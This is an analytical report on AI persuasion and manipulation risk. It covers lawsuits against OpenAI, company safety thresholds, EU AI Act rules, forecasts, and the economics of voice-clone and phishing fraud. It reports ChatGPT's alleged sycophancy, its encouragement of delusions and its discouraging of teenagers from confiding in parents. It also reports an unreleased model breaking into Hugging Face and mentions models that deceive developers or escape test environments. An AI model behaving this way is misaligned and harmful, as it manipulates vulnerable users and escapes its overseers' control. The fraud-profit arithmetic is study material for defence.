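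People who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers say they can't tell whether loneliness led people to the AI, the AI made them lonelier, or something else explains both. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports a possible mechanism, that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less contact with people. Chatbots may be displacing friends, but the same pattern could appear if people are withdrawing from their friends for other reasons.

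### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

American states have accused OpenAI of harming users and misleading them about the danger. Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

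The states' main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They present ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was manipulating users to make them dependent. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

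These are allegations, and the number of states adds less weight than it seems to, because the eight October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages and are not eight independent investigations. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update supports the claim that training on approval produced sycophancy, but it describes a mistake and does not show that the company intended to make people dependent.

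A transcript can show that a chatbot encouraged a delusion, which is more direct evidence about its behaviour than any survey. It's much harder to establish what the user would have done otherwise. The small average effects in the OpenAI and MIT trial don't refute the allegations either. If 0.07% of people show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, a sample of 981 would be expected to include less than one of them:

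981 × 0.0007 ≈ 0.7

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, but conceded that no system can be perfect. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August. OpenAI also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information, building skills or productivity, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. That average could still include some heavy users. If 95% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on it and 5% spent an hour and 40 minutes, the average would be 14.5 minutes.

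## Manipulation thresholds in company frameworks and European law

The states suing OpenAI want courts to decide, after the fact, whether a chatbot manipulated people. A capability threshold is supposed to work earlier, by making a company add safeguards before it releases a dangerous model. AI companies have found such thresholds easier to write for weapons and hacking than for manipulation. OpenAI removed its persuasion threshold in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added one for manipulation five months later. The European Union (EU) instead banned AI systems that manipulate people into significant harm.

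### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. This version covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each risk from low to critical and could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place.

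A medium score for persuasion meant a model could write about as persuasively as a typical human author. A high score meant it was roughly as persuasive as a country's most influential persuaders, such as leading politicians. A critical score meant it could convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief against their own interests.

The medium and high levels therefore compare a model with the attacker's skill, while the critical level compares it with the target's defences. Fraud falls between these two standards because a fraudster can succeed without being able to convince almost everyone. A system that deceives only 1% of people would be far below the critical level, but it could still do great harm by contacting enough people.

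In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o as barely medium risk for persuasion. It had compared the model's political articles and chatbot conversations with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, but they did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI rated the model's voice as low risk. In a survey of more than 3,800 people, its audio clips had 78% of the effect of human clips, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations.

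Those voice tests measured how well GPT-4o argued aloud, not whether it could imitate a particular person's voice. OpenAI treated imitation as a separate problem with the product. It limited the model to a few preset voices and added software to cut off any output that deviated from them. A company can therefore rate a model's voice as low-risk for persuasion while taking the danger of cloning seriously.

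Two years later, a study by Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than world-champion debaters in typed conversations. The debaters weren't politicians, and participants recorded their opinions on a slider rather than voting. Even so, OpenAI would have had trouble justifying a medium rating for these systems on its original scale, which it had abandoned by then. A high rating would have required the company to make them less persuasive or keep them off the market.

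### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi reproduced the company's explanation for leaving out persuasion. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit the new criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It also said that its rules already prohibited using its products to manipulate political views and that it investigated misuse such as influence operations.

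According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk must meet five criteria to be included in OpenAI's framework. It must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Severity is the hardest criterion for fraud to meet. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. The FBI recorded $20.9 billion in losses from all online crime in 2025. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, those losses would have to be almost ten times as high, and AI would have to cause all of them, to qualify as severe.

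Political persuasion less clearly meets the last criterion, because most of AI's effect on attitudes in the debating contests had faded when researchers checked months later. But an election held the day after a persuasive campaign can't be undone when voters' opinions drift back, and a bank transfer can't be undone either.

The measurability criterion is a weaker reason for leaving persuasion out. An AI safety researcher speaking anonymously to Fortune (2025) defended the change, partly by arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before a model's release and is vaguer than a risk like chemical weapons. He thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious uses. Yet researchers have since measured persuasion in tens of thousands of people, with control groups and fairly small margins of error. They can't easily measure how much harm the persuasion will do once a model is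 in use, but the same is true of a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, which OpenAI still tracks.

One critic told Fortune that the removal was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI cared mainly about revenue. Thezvi objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the less developed risks it still planned to research, and thought it was hopeless to defend only against attacks that someone could describe in detail. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, was more neutral, and told Fortune that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or for its other policies.

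Nine days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI began releasing the update that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The old persuasion category would probably not have stopped the update, because OpenAI had used that category to test how well a model argued about politics, whereas the updated model harmed people by agreeing with them.

### OpenAI's new rules in 2026

OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules again in August 2026, for reasons unrelated to persuasion. One of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra seemed close to a critical level of hacking ability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to update its Preparedness Framework and described new monitoring, alignment and security measures. These all concern models that hack, deceive their developers or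 escape their test environments, and the document doesn't mention models persuading users.

OpenAI had not restored persuasion as a tracked category by 17 November, when it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The card still covered three categories of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI addresses manipulation again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet its obligations under California law and a European code of practice. The framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks and defines it as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", with examples such as influence operations and election interference. It describes three tiers of ability for hacking and for biological and chemical weapons, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that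 monitoring models after release may work better for these risks than testing them beforehand.

OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework is still its foundation for managing the most serious risks. So the company now acknowledges manipulation as a systemic risk, but no manipulation test result would automatically trigger extra safeguards.

The definition of severe harm in the governance framework is also a poor fit for fraud. It includes risks of more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". The largest loss that prosecutors attributed to one company in the New York impersonation case was $11.6 million, about 86 times too small. Even the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses for 2025 falls short, and it came from 22,364 separate complaints:

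$893 million ÷ 22,364 ≈ $40,000 per complaint

$1 billion ÷ $40,000 = 25,000 complaints

An AI system could contribute to 25,000 frauds of average size and cause $1 billion in damage without any single incident being large enough to count. OpenAI's word "including" allows for other severe harms, but the only numbers it gives describe a disaster that happens all at once.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

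Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* on 22 September 2025. The company calls it a critical capability level, meaning a level of ability at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google keeps the threshold in the version in force since April 2026, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and labels it exploratory.

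A model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must occur during interactions with the model and must reasonably be expected to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

"Systematically" presumably rules out a lucky success with one gullible person. Google sets no number for "substantially". Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot would surely fall short, while their open conversation, which moved opinion by 21 points, might be enough. But the study measured opinions about economic policy, and Google requires a change in behaviour as well as belief. The charity experiment did measure behaviour, although AI's advantage over professional canvassers was only about 15 pence per person.

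The definition also requires the behaviour to have serious consequences. Google DeepMind (2026) has run manipulation studies in areas such as finance and health, where a bad decision can cost someone their savings or make them ill. A chatbot that persuaded thousands of people to stop taking their medication would fit this requirement far better than one that changed their minds about college fees.

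The phrase about interactions with the model excludes a lot of fraud. Arup's employee apparently watched a recording and never interacted with a model. A phishing email is normally a single message. In the New York case, if the allegations are true, victims did talk to a cloned voice, but people wrote the script and decided what to say. The definition fits much better with a chatbot that conducts a romance scam by itself, but the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed had not described one.

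"Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, so losses that criminals would have caused anyway don't count. "Expected" means that Google can weigh the size of a harm by its probability. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of enabling a $10 billion fraud:

0.05 × $10 billion = $500 million

A model certain to enable 20,000 extra frauds of $25,000 each also has an expected harm of $500 million. Google's wording therefore allows many small losses to be counted together, an advantage over OpenAI's single-incident figures. However, its requirement for interaction makes it hard to apply to most phishing and voice cloning.

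Google acts before a model reaches the critical level. Its early tests have a lower alert threshold, and crossing it triggers a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level, Google has to produce a safety case, a structured argument that its safeguards have reduced the risk enough, before releasing the model to the public.

It also recommends protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. It doesn't recommend stricter security for manipulation, on the grounds that such harm develops relatively slowly and society can defend itself. The evidence partly supports the claim about society's defences. A bank's back office stopped one of the alleged New York payments, and people resisted a political chatbot much better after reading its instructions. Security training has worked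 less well. A fraud victim can also lose everything in an afternoon, even if harm to society builds up slowly.

In April 2026 Google introduced a second kind of threshold, the tracked capability level, for less extreme risks that appear at lower levels of ability. It set these levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not for manipulation. This omission is odd because fairly weak systems can cause harm through voice cloning and phishing, and a lower threshold would suit those harms better than the critical one.

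The omission matters because Google deems a model that reaches none of the thresholds acceptable for release under the framework, on the grounds that it shouldn't have the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. For manipulation, this assumes that harm starts at high ability, but voice-cloning software with almost no general competence fooled many listeners. Google could still block a model that passes under this framework by applying its other safety rules.

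In its November 2025 safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, Google assessed the model for harmful manipulation along with weapons, hacking and AI research, and concluded that it had not reached any critical capability level. A model could outperform a skilled human persuader and still fall below the manipulation threshold, because that threshold requires severe additional harm.

### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic considered a persuasion threshold for its Claude models but decided against one, which left their persuasive ability without a limit. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it recognised that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said the ability was not well enough understood to include in its commitments. It relied instead on its usage policy, which prohibits customers from using Claude for fraud, phishing and influence operations.

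xAI, the developer of Grok, includes manipulation in its assessments. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) places it beside weapons and cybersecurity in a section on capabilities that people could use for good or harm.

### What Article 5 prohibits

The EU's AI Act starts from harm to individuals. Article 5 contains two bans on manipulation, which have applied since 2 February 2025 to companies that sell, supply or use an AI system.

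The first ban covers systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The person must also take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so.

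A cloned-voice scam seems to meet each of these conditions. The voice is deceptive, it prevents an informed decision, the victim would not have paid a stranger, and losing several thousand euros is significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the similar example of a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative with a synthetic voice to scam someone.

It is less clear who has broken the law when a human criminal runs the scam. Someone who types a script into an ordinary voice-cloning service is using an AI system to deceive, but the service may have been built for audiobooks, and selling it is not automatically illegal. The case against the seller would be stronger if it advertised the service for impersonation or ignored obvious abuse.

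Phishing can meet the conditions too, but a click alone would not be enough. The clicks in Czybik and colleagues' experiment cost nobody any money. A real attack that emptied someone's account would be a much stronger case. Losing $136, the average payoff Heiding and colleagues used, might not be a significant harm for most people, even if the sender made a large profit from thousands of victims.

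The second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". Here, too, the system must distort behaviour and cause, or be likely to cause, significant harm. But it need not use a manipulative technique, and the effect can be unintended.

That makes the ban relevant to chatbots that flatter teenagers. A company that never meant to make young users dependent could still be responsible if its chatbot exploited their age and seriously harmed them. As with the American lawsuits, the hard part would be proving that the chatbot caused the harm. But the Act's introductory text covers harm that accumulates over time, which suits a relationship with a chatbot better than a definition based on single incidents.

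The second ban covers only some human weaknesses. Almost everyone has trouble telling a good voice clone from a real voice, and a frightened parent isn't vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty. The ban doesn't list loneliness either. If either ban covers weaknesses that nearly everyone shares, it is the first.

Since August 2025, authorities have been able to fine companies that break either ban up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Such a fine might deter OpenAI or Google, but would hardly deter a gang that already risks prison for fraud. In the New York case, ordinary criminal law led to arrests, and the American states are suing OpenAI mainly for misleading customers about safety.

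### The European code of practice

The EU also has rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies can follow them by signing a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, and xAI has signed its chapter on safety and security. The Commission gained the power to enforce the underlying rules in August 2026.

That chapter names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons, hacking and loss of control. The code describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers", and singles out long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

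This is closer to Google's threshold than to Article 5, because it concerns what a model could do to society. An attack on one accountant would not normally qualify, however convincing it was. A personalised phishing campaign against millions of people might qualify, as might an AI system that spent weeks winning a minister's trust.

The code also requires companies to define measurable risk tiers for each of the four risks. OpenAI's governance framework mentions a "risk tier" for manipulation but never describes it, which is hard to reconcile with that requirement. Google's critical level comes closer to meeting it, although the company would still need to say how large a "substantial" change is.

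### Which rules the voice and phishing results would trigger

The table applies each rule to the evidence on cloned voices and AI-written phishing.

| Rule | What it measures | Whom it protects | Cloned-voice scam | AI-written phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's persuasion scale, 2023–2025 | Ability, mostly compared with human persuaders | The public, by limiting releases | No, because it rates arguments and not imitation | Medium at most, which allowed release |
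| OpenAI's governance framework, 2026 | No tier for manipulation | Voters and the public | No | Not as manipulation |
| Google's critical level | Ability to change belief and behaviour, and expected harm | People in high-stakes situations | Only if the model talks to victims itself | Unlikely for single emails |
| EU code of practice | Ability to distort behaviour or beliefs | Large populations and important decision-makers | Unlikely | Possibly, in a mass campaign |
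| Article 5 of the AI Act | Effect on behaviour, and harm | Any person, with a separate ban for some vulnerable groups | Probably, if it causes significant harm | Yes, if the loss is significant |

Phishing could count towards a hacking threshold, because it is often the first step in breaking into a computer network. Writing convincing emails would not be enough to reach OpenAI's second tier for hacking, though. One example in that tier is a model that can automate existing cyberattacks and increase their volume, and personalising emails for 3 cents each does increase volume. But the tier's main description requires a model to automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target, or to find and exploit useful security flaws.

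Only Article 5 clearly covers the harms for which there is already good evidence, and it applies after someone has built or used a harmful system. The company thresholds are meant for future AI systems much more capable of manipulation, so ordinary fraud could keep growing even if all of them worked exactly as written.

### The case for relying on product rules

Companies might be right to leave such harms to product rules, meaning the conditions they set for customers, the limits they build into a service and the monitoring they do after release. Much of the damage depends on exposure and the target's defences, neither of which a company can observe by testing a model before release. For example, a chatbot that is harmless on a shopping website may be dangerous when a romance scammer uses it.

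A persuasion threshold could also discourage useful abilities. In most of the political experiments, AI moved opinion by giving people facts and evidence, which also makes a chatbot good at correcting conspiracy theories. A developer who had to keep persuasion below a fixed level might produce a model that explains things badly.

For cloning and phishing, a threshold on the newest models would come too late. Small, freely available models wrote the Braunschweig emails, and a commercial service made the cloned voices. If one company held back its next model, a gang could keep using the software it already had. Checking that customers have permission to clone a voice would probably prevent more fraud, and so would delaying unusual bank payments.

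OpenAI already limits what GPT-6 Astra will do for customers who ask for help with fraud, and this limit doesn't depend on whether the model is unusually good at fraud. OpenAI reports that the model responds more safely than an earlier one when someone asks it to carry out a task involving fraud.

### The case against relying on them

Product rules such as terms of service don't restrain someone who steals a model, and they have little effect on someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home. Google says it protects model weights because anyone who obtains them may be able to remove the safeguards. A pre-release threshold at least makes a company consider manipulation before it publishes the weights, while it can still withhold them.

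Even on its own service, a company sees only part of a fraud. A scam worker may ask a chatbot to translate an affectionate message or make an email sound more natural, and thousands of honest customers make the same requests. The company doesn't see the victim's reply or the bank transfer. Monitoring is more promising for large influence operations, where many accounts behave alike.

Monitoring also depends on knowing what to watch. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. A company that no longer tests how persuasive its models are could make the same mistake with manipulation.

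Some product rules are weak. The AI Act requires companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, but such a label made no detectable difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy didn't prevent the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

Testing persuasion would not cost much. Paying 2,000 people £12 an hour for a 20-minute session comes to:

2,000 × ⅓ hour × £12 = £8,000

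Staff and computing would add to this, but the total would still be tiny for a company that trains frontier models. OpenAI could restore the measurement without restoring the old rule that a high score blocks a release. It could publish each new model's score next to those of skilled humans and require a closer look at fraud, elections and vulnerable users when the score rose sharply. That would do little about today's cloned voices, but it would give some warning if a new model became much better at changing what people do. Product rules alone provide no such warning until people have started using the model.

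## Forecasting when harm begins

Even if a company measured how persuasive each new model was, it would still have to work out what a rising score meant for when people would get hurt. A comparison of the cases shows that scores are only loosely related to the timing of harm. Most dates in the table are when researchers published a test, so the ability itself may have arrived earlier.

| Case | Weakness | AI passed the target's defences | AI matched the attacker's skill | Recorded harm | What limited the harm |
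|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned voices | Trust in a voice that sounds right | By 2025, in listening tests | Not tested against impressionists | About $5 million in US complaints about relatives in distress, 2025 | Calling back, code words |
| Impersonated executives | Obedience to a boss who asks for secrecy | January 2024 | People supplied most of the skill | $25.6 million at Arup, 2024 | A colleague who could hold the payment |
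| Phishing | Trust in messages about one's own work | By 2023 | Perhaps in 2024, in a small test | No separate count | Banks, logins with a second check |
| Persuasion contests | Inability to check claims during a conversation | By 2025 | By June 2026 | None | Most of the effect faded within months |
| Persuasion in daily life | The same | Barely, in a 2026 trial | Unknown | None measured | Few people start the conversation |
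| Flattering chatbots | Liking for agreement and company | 1966, in anecdotes | About level with a stranger, behind a human peer | Alleged in lawsuits, with no count | Short daily use by most people |

AI has done best against human experts in persuasion contests, which caused no recorded harm, while Arup lost its money to what was apparently a recorded video. Matching a skilled human attacker is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI system to do serious damage. In each of the expensive frauds, a deceived employee could send a large sum somewhere the company could not easily get it back.

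The dates for the target's defences are less useful than they look, because ordinary phishing emails were getting past some people long before language models could write them. Publication dates can also mislead forecasters. Arup paid fraudsters before researchers had published the best listening tests of commercial voice clones, so a forecaster who waited for those tests would have predicted this kind of fraud only after it had happened.

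### Altman's prediction after three years

In October 2023 Altman predicted superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence. Superhuman persuasion has largely arrived in typed conversation. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, called the contest results "definitive" in his newsletter *Import AI 462*, but they are definitive only for typed chats with strangers.

General intelligence is harder to score, and different tests produce opposite results. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, including architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers gave an AI agent (a model that works through a task by itself) the same brief and files as the professional. Trained evaluators then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the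 agent's work as at least as good as the professional's.

In October 2025 the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026. The model still failed most projects, though it came out five months after the study that found AI more persuasive than champion debaters.

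Altman was right by this measure. But no single human would do well on the index either, because it compares an agent with a different specialist on each project, and an animator would presumably fail at architecture. The index also leaves out work that requires dealing with other people, so being persuasive doesn't raise an agent's score.

Progress in mathematics is evidence for the opposite view. AI resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in the six months to December 2026, according to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026). The previous record for a whole year was four. On 20 November, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal models proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem.

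OpenAI had published results on 372 open problems in a single release in October. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, the model fully solved 63% of these, and each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing. It had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved about 6% of them:

0.63 × 372 ÷ 4,000 ≈ 0.06

A 6% success rate is impressive on problems that mathematicians had failed to solve, though it would be poor on freelance projects, which professionals have already completed.

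The verdict on Altman therefore depends on what counts as general intelligence.

| Meaning of general intelligence | State of AI in late 2026 | Verdict on "well before" |
|---|---|---|
| Beating the best specialists at a very hard intellectual task, such as mathematics | Reached within months of the persuasion result | Wrong |
| Human level at most remote work | Best agent passes 41.3% of projects | Right about the order, by at least five months |
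| Better than people at nearly everything | Not reached | Right about the order, with the length of the gap unknown |

Altman's wording fits the last row best. A system that can prove famous theorems but fails more than half of a set of freelance jobs isn't superhuman at general intelligence. He was right that persuasion would come first, at least in typed conversation, but it is too early to say whether it came *well* before.

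The claim that harm begins at human weak points needs a gap before *general competence*, which is a lower bar. The Remote Labor Index allows a rough estimate of that gap. Percentages can't keep rising at the same rate, so it is better to use odds, meaning passes divided by failures:

October 2025: 0.025 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.026

November 2026: 0.413 ÷ 0.587 ≈ 0.70

The odds of the best agent passing a project rose about 27-fold in roughly a year. At that pace, the best agent would pass half the projects around the end of 2026 and 90% of them by about August 2027. Superhuman typed persuasion would then have arrived 6 to 14 months before general competence. However, two scores from different companies' agents are weak evidence of a trend, and the remaining projects may be the hardest. The forecast also depends on the choice of agent, since Anthropic's table puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at only about 21%.

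A one-year gap would give criminals enough time to adapt, since they can change their software in an afternoon, but most legislatures would need longer to pass a law in response.

### What Kokotajlo and Barnes expected

Other people had expected persuasion to come early. In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo considered how AI might reshape beliefs without having general intelligence, though he labelled the post speculation. He expected progress to be "gradual and slow" and defences to improve too, so that public debate would get worse but not collapse. His forecast has held up fairly well for politics, where eight weeks with a covert chatbot moved opinion by about 1 percentage point. He was less accurate about the speed of progress, since AI was beating world-champion debaters within six years.

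In *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes defined three milestones and estimated the chance that each would become possible, with about $100 million of extra work, at least a year before AI could plan strategically over months. By strategic planning she meant something like doing 90% of a chief executive's job.

| Milestone | Effect on about half of people | Barnes's probability |
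|---|---|---|
| Highly competent persuader | They trust it over other sources for the next few days, despite a warning that it may be lying | 15% |
| Companion | After some months they have a bond with it, and it sways their opinions as much as a charismatic partner would | 30% |
| Assistant | They turn to it for advice before their friends and let it filter much of their information | 30% |

Barnes called these "very made-up numbers". By these numbers, each milestone has at least a 70% chance of coming too late to matter much by itself, so she was more doubtful than Altman.

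The trials so far don't match Barnes's milestones closely enough to show whether AI has reached them. The limited evidence suggests that it hasn't reached the first, because people resisted a chatbot much better after reading its instructions. The four-week trial of ChatGPT found little emotional dependence on average, but most participants used it for only a few minutes a day, and Barnes had in mind a companion tailored to each person.

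Her reasoning has done better than her milestones. She argued that persuasion suits machine learning because feedback is quick and cheap. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, and each person could report afterwards what they believed. The large British study of 2025 needed far fewer. It trained its most successful method on 56,283 conversations, which at her rate would have cost:

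56,283 × $20 ÷ 6 ≈ $188,000

That is less than 0.2% of her budget. Barnes also warned that training on simple customer feedback would tend to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's sycophantic update in April 2025 was a good example.

### The view that mathematics would come first

Barnes was doubtful mainly because our ancestors benefited from manipulating others and from resisting manipulation, so evolution should have left few easy tricks for a machine to find.

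A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay about AI and political power, predicted that AI would become superhuman at mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution shaped people heavily for persuasion and hardly at all for mathematics. The commenter expected the same of programming and other fields in which a computer can check the answer. Persuasion is harder to check, since people who move a slider to report a change of opinion may not hold the new opinion for long. The commenter had doubts about the prediction, though, because language models were already writing good legal arguments.

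The commenter seems to have been wrong about the dates, since the study of the debaters came out in June 2026, before most of the famous mathematical results. But AI's lead over humans is much larger in mathematics than in debate. AI beat the coached debaters by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and only tied with them when it had to write at human length and speed. In mathematics it solved problems that no one had been able to solve, including one that had been open for more than 160 years.

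Evolution may also have prepared people mainly for the kinds of manipulation their ancestors met. People in the Stone Age never had to judge a stranger who imitated their daughter's voice or made 37 factual claims in 15 minutes. Text and telephone calls remove many of the cues people use to judge a speaker, such as a face, a shared history and the reactions of bystanders. The evolutionary argument is stronger where those cues remain, and the contests did not test AI in such settings.

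### When an attack pays

For fraud, the order in which AI passes various human skills matters less than whether an attack makes money. Suppose each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *s* and brings in *G* when it succeeds. The average profit is:

profit per attempt = s × G − c

This is positive when s × G is greater than c. Dividing both sides by G gives the break-even rule:

an attack pays when s > c ÷ G

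The success rate a fraudster needs is therefore the cost of an attempt divided by the gain from a success. It doesn't depend on how well an expert would do.

A hypothetical telephone scam brings in $2,000 per victim. A human caller spends $10 worth of time on each call and deceives one person in 1,000. An AI caller cuts the cost per call to 20 cents.

| | Human caller | AI, equally convincing | AI, half as convincing |
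|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per call | $10.00 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Success rate needed to break even | 0.5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Actual success rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.05% |
| Average profit per call | −$8.00 | $1.80 | $0.80 |

At the old cost, a sensible criminal would not make these calls. At the new cost, the calls are profitable even though the AI is no more convincing than a human caller, and they would still be profitable if it were half as good. A forecaster who tracked only persuasiveness would miss this change.

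The same rule shows which people become worth attacking. If 1 in 1,000 calls succeeds, the human caller must take at least $10,000 from each victim to break even, while the AI caller needs only $200. As costs fall, this kind of fraud can spread from companies and rich people to people with modest savings.

A forecaster can also compare the effect of cheaper calls with the effect of a higher success rate. If a call costs $10 at first and the cost halves every year, it falls below the average takings of $2 per call after about 2.3 years. Doubling the success rate raises the average takings to $4, which brings the date forward by exactly one year.

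A fiftyfold fall in cost is realistic for some attackers but not for others. The professional canvassers in the contests cost £140 an hour, or about £33 for a typical 14-minute conversation. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a token being a chunk of text usually a little shorter than a word. If it wrote 1,600 tokens during a conversation and read 7,000, the cost would be:

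7,000 × $0.000008 + 1,600 × $0.00004 ≈ $0.12

That is hundreds of times cheaper than the canvasser. (Anthropic prohibits fraud, so a criminal would more likely use a free model, which might cost even less.) But a worker on $2.25 an hour costs only 53 cents for the same 14 minutes, about four times as much as the AI. Some romance-scam insiders said trafficked workers were cheaper than the models. AI therefore saves the most money in frauds that need skilled, well-paid people, and very little in bulk spam, which was almost free already.

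The rule leaves out the cost of building the software. Heiding and colleagues estimate that an automated phishing system costs $16,000 to build. A gang that spent that much would need about 8,900 calls at $1.80 each to recover the money. That's a serious obstacle for someone working alone, but not for a group that can call thousands of people a day.

### Why harm is harder to date than the weakness

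People's hearing will probably be about as good in 2030 as it was in 2020. If hearing stays fixed and only the software changes, a researcher can play each year's best voice clones to similar listeners, plot their d-prime and estimate when it will reach 0.

It is hard to forecast when d-prime will reach 0. In the two online games that Müller and Choong compared, d-prime fell from 1.2 in 2021 to 0.9 in the results they published in 2026. A straight line through those points reaches 0 in 2041. For the commercial systems in the second game, d-prime was 0.6, and a line from 1.2 to 0.6 reaches 0 in 2031. Yet listeners in London had a d-prime of only 0.1 in 2025. The forecasts disagree because the experiments used different software and recordings. Using the same test each year would avoid most of this disagreement.

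A better listening test would do little to help forecast when harm begins. Criminals first have to adopt the software and reach enough people, and then a payment has to go through. Each of these steps can take months or years, and how victims, banks and police respond affects what follows.

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI-related losses to scams that imitate a relative in distress will pass $1 billion a year. In the FBI's 2025 figures, these losses were just over $5 million.

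| Annual growth in losses | First year above $1 billion |
|---|---|
| Losses triple | 2030 |
| Losses double | 2033 |
| Losses rise by 20% | 2055 |

The voice software could be equally good in all three cases. The difference could come entirely from how many calls criminals make and how often people ring back.

Harm can also begin while the average listener still does better than guessing. Mai and colleagues' listeners caught 73% of the fakes in 2023, but a gang that can call thousands of people may make a lot of money from the 27% that listeners miss.

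The delay depends on how the money moves. A company may need two people to approve a large payment, which gives the second person a chance to stop it. Someone who sends cryptocurrency from a phone usually has nobody to stop them. The harm from a flattering chatbot may not involve a payment at all.

### Defences improve too

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts a friend's argument that societies don't fail as suddenly as a hacked server does, because people notice strange events, adjust and push back. The essay responds that dictators have taken over countries despite such resistance, and that an AI could support several ambitious people at once, fail for years and wait for a crisis.

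The reply works better for seizing power than for fraud. A would-be dictator may need to succeed only once, whereas a gang has to keep deceiving people after banks and newspapers have described its methods. If the number of attempts doubles every year, the success rate has to halve every year to keep losses level. Judging by the large hospital trial, security training has reduced the success rate by far less than that, but checks on payments might come close.

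Suppose a bank holds every payment above $200 to a new recipient for a day, and customers realise their mistake in time to cancel. In the earlier example, the most the AI caller can get from each victim falls from $2,000 to $200:

0.001 × $200 − $0.20 = $0

The calls no longer make a profit, although the bank's customers are as easy to fool as before.

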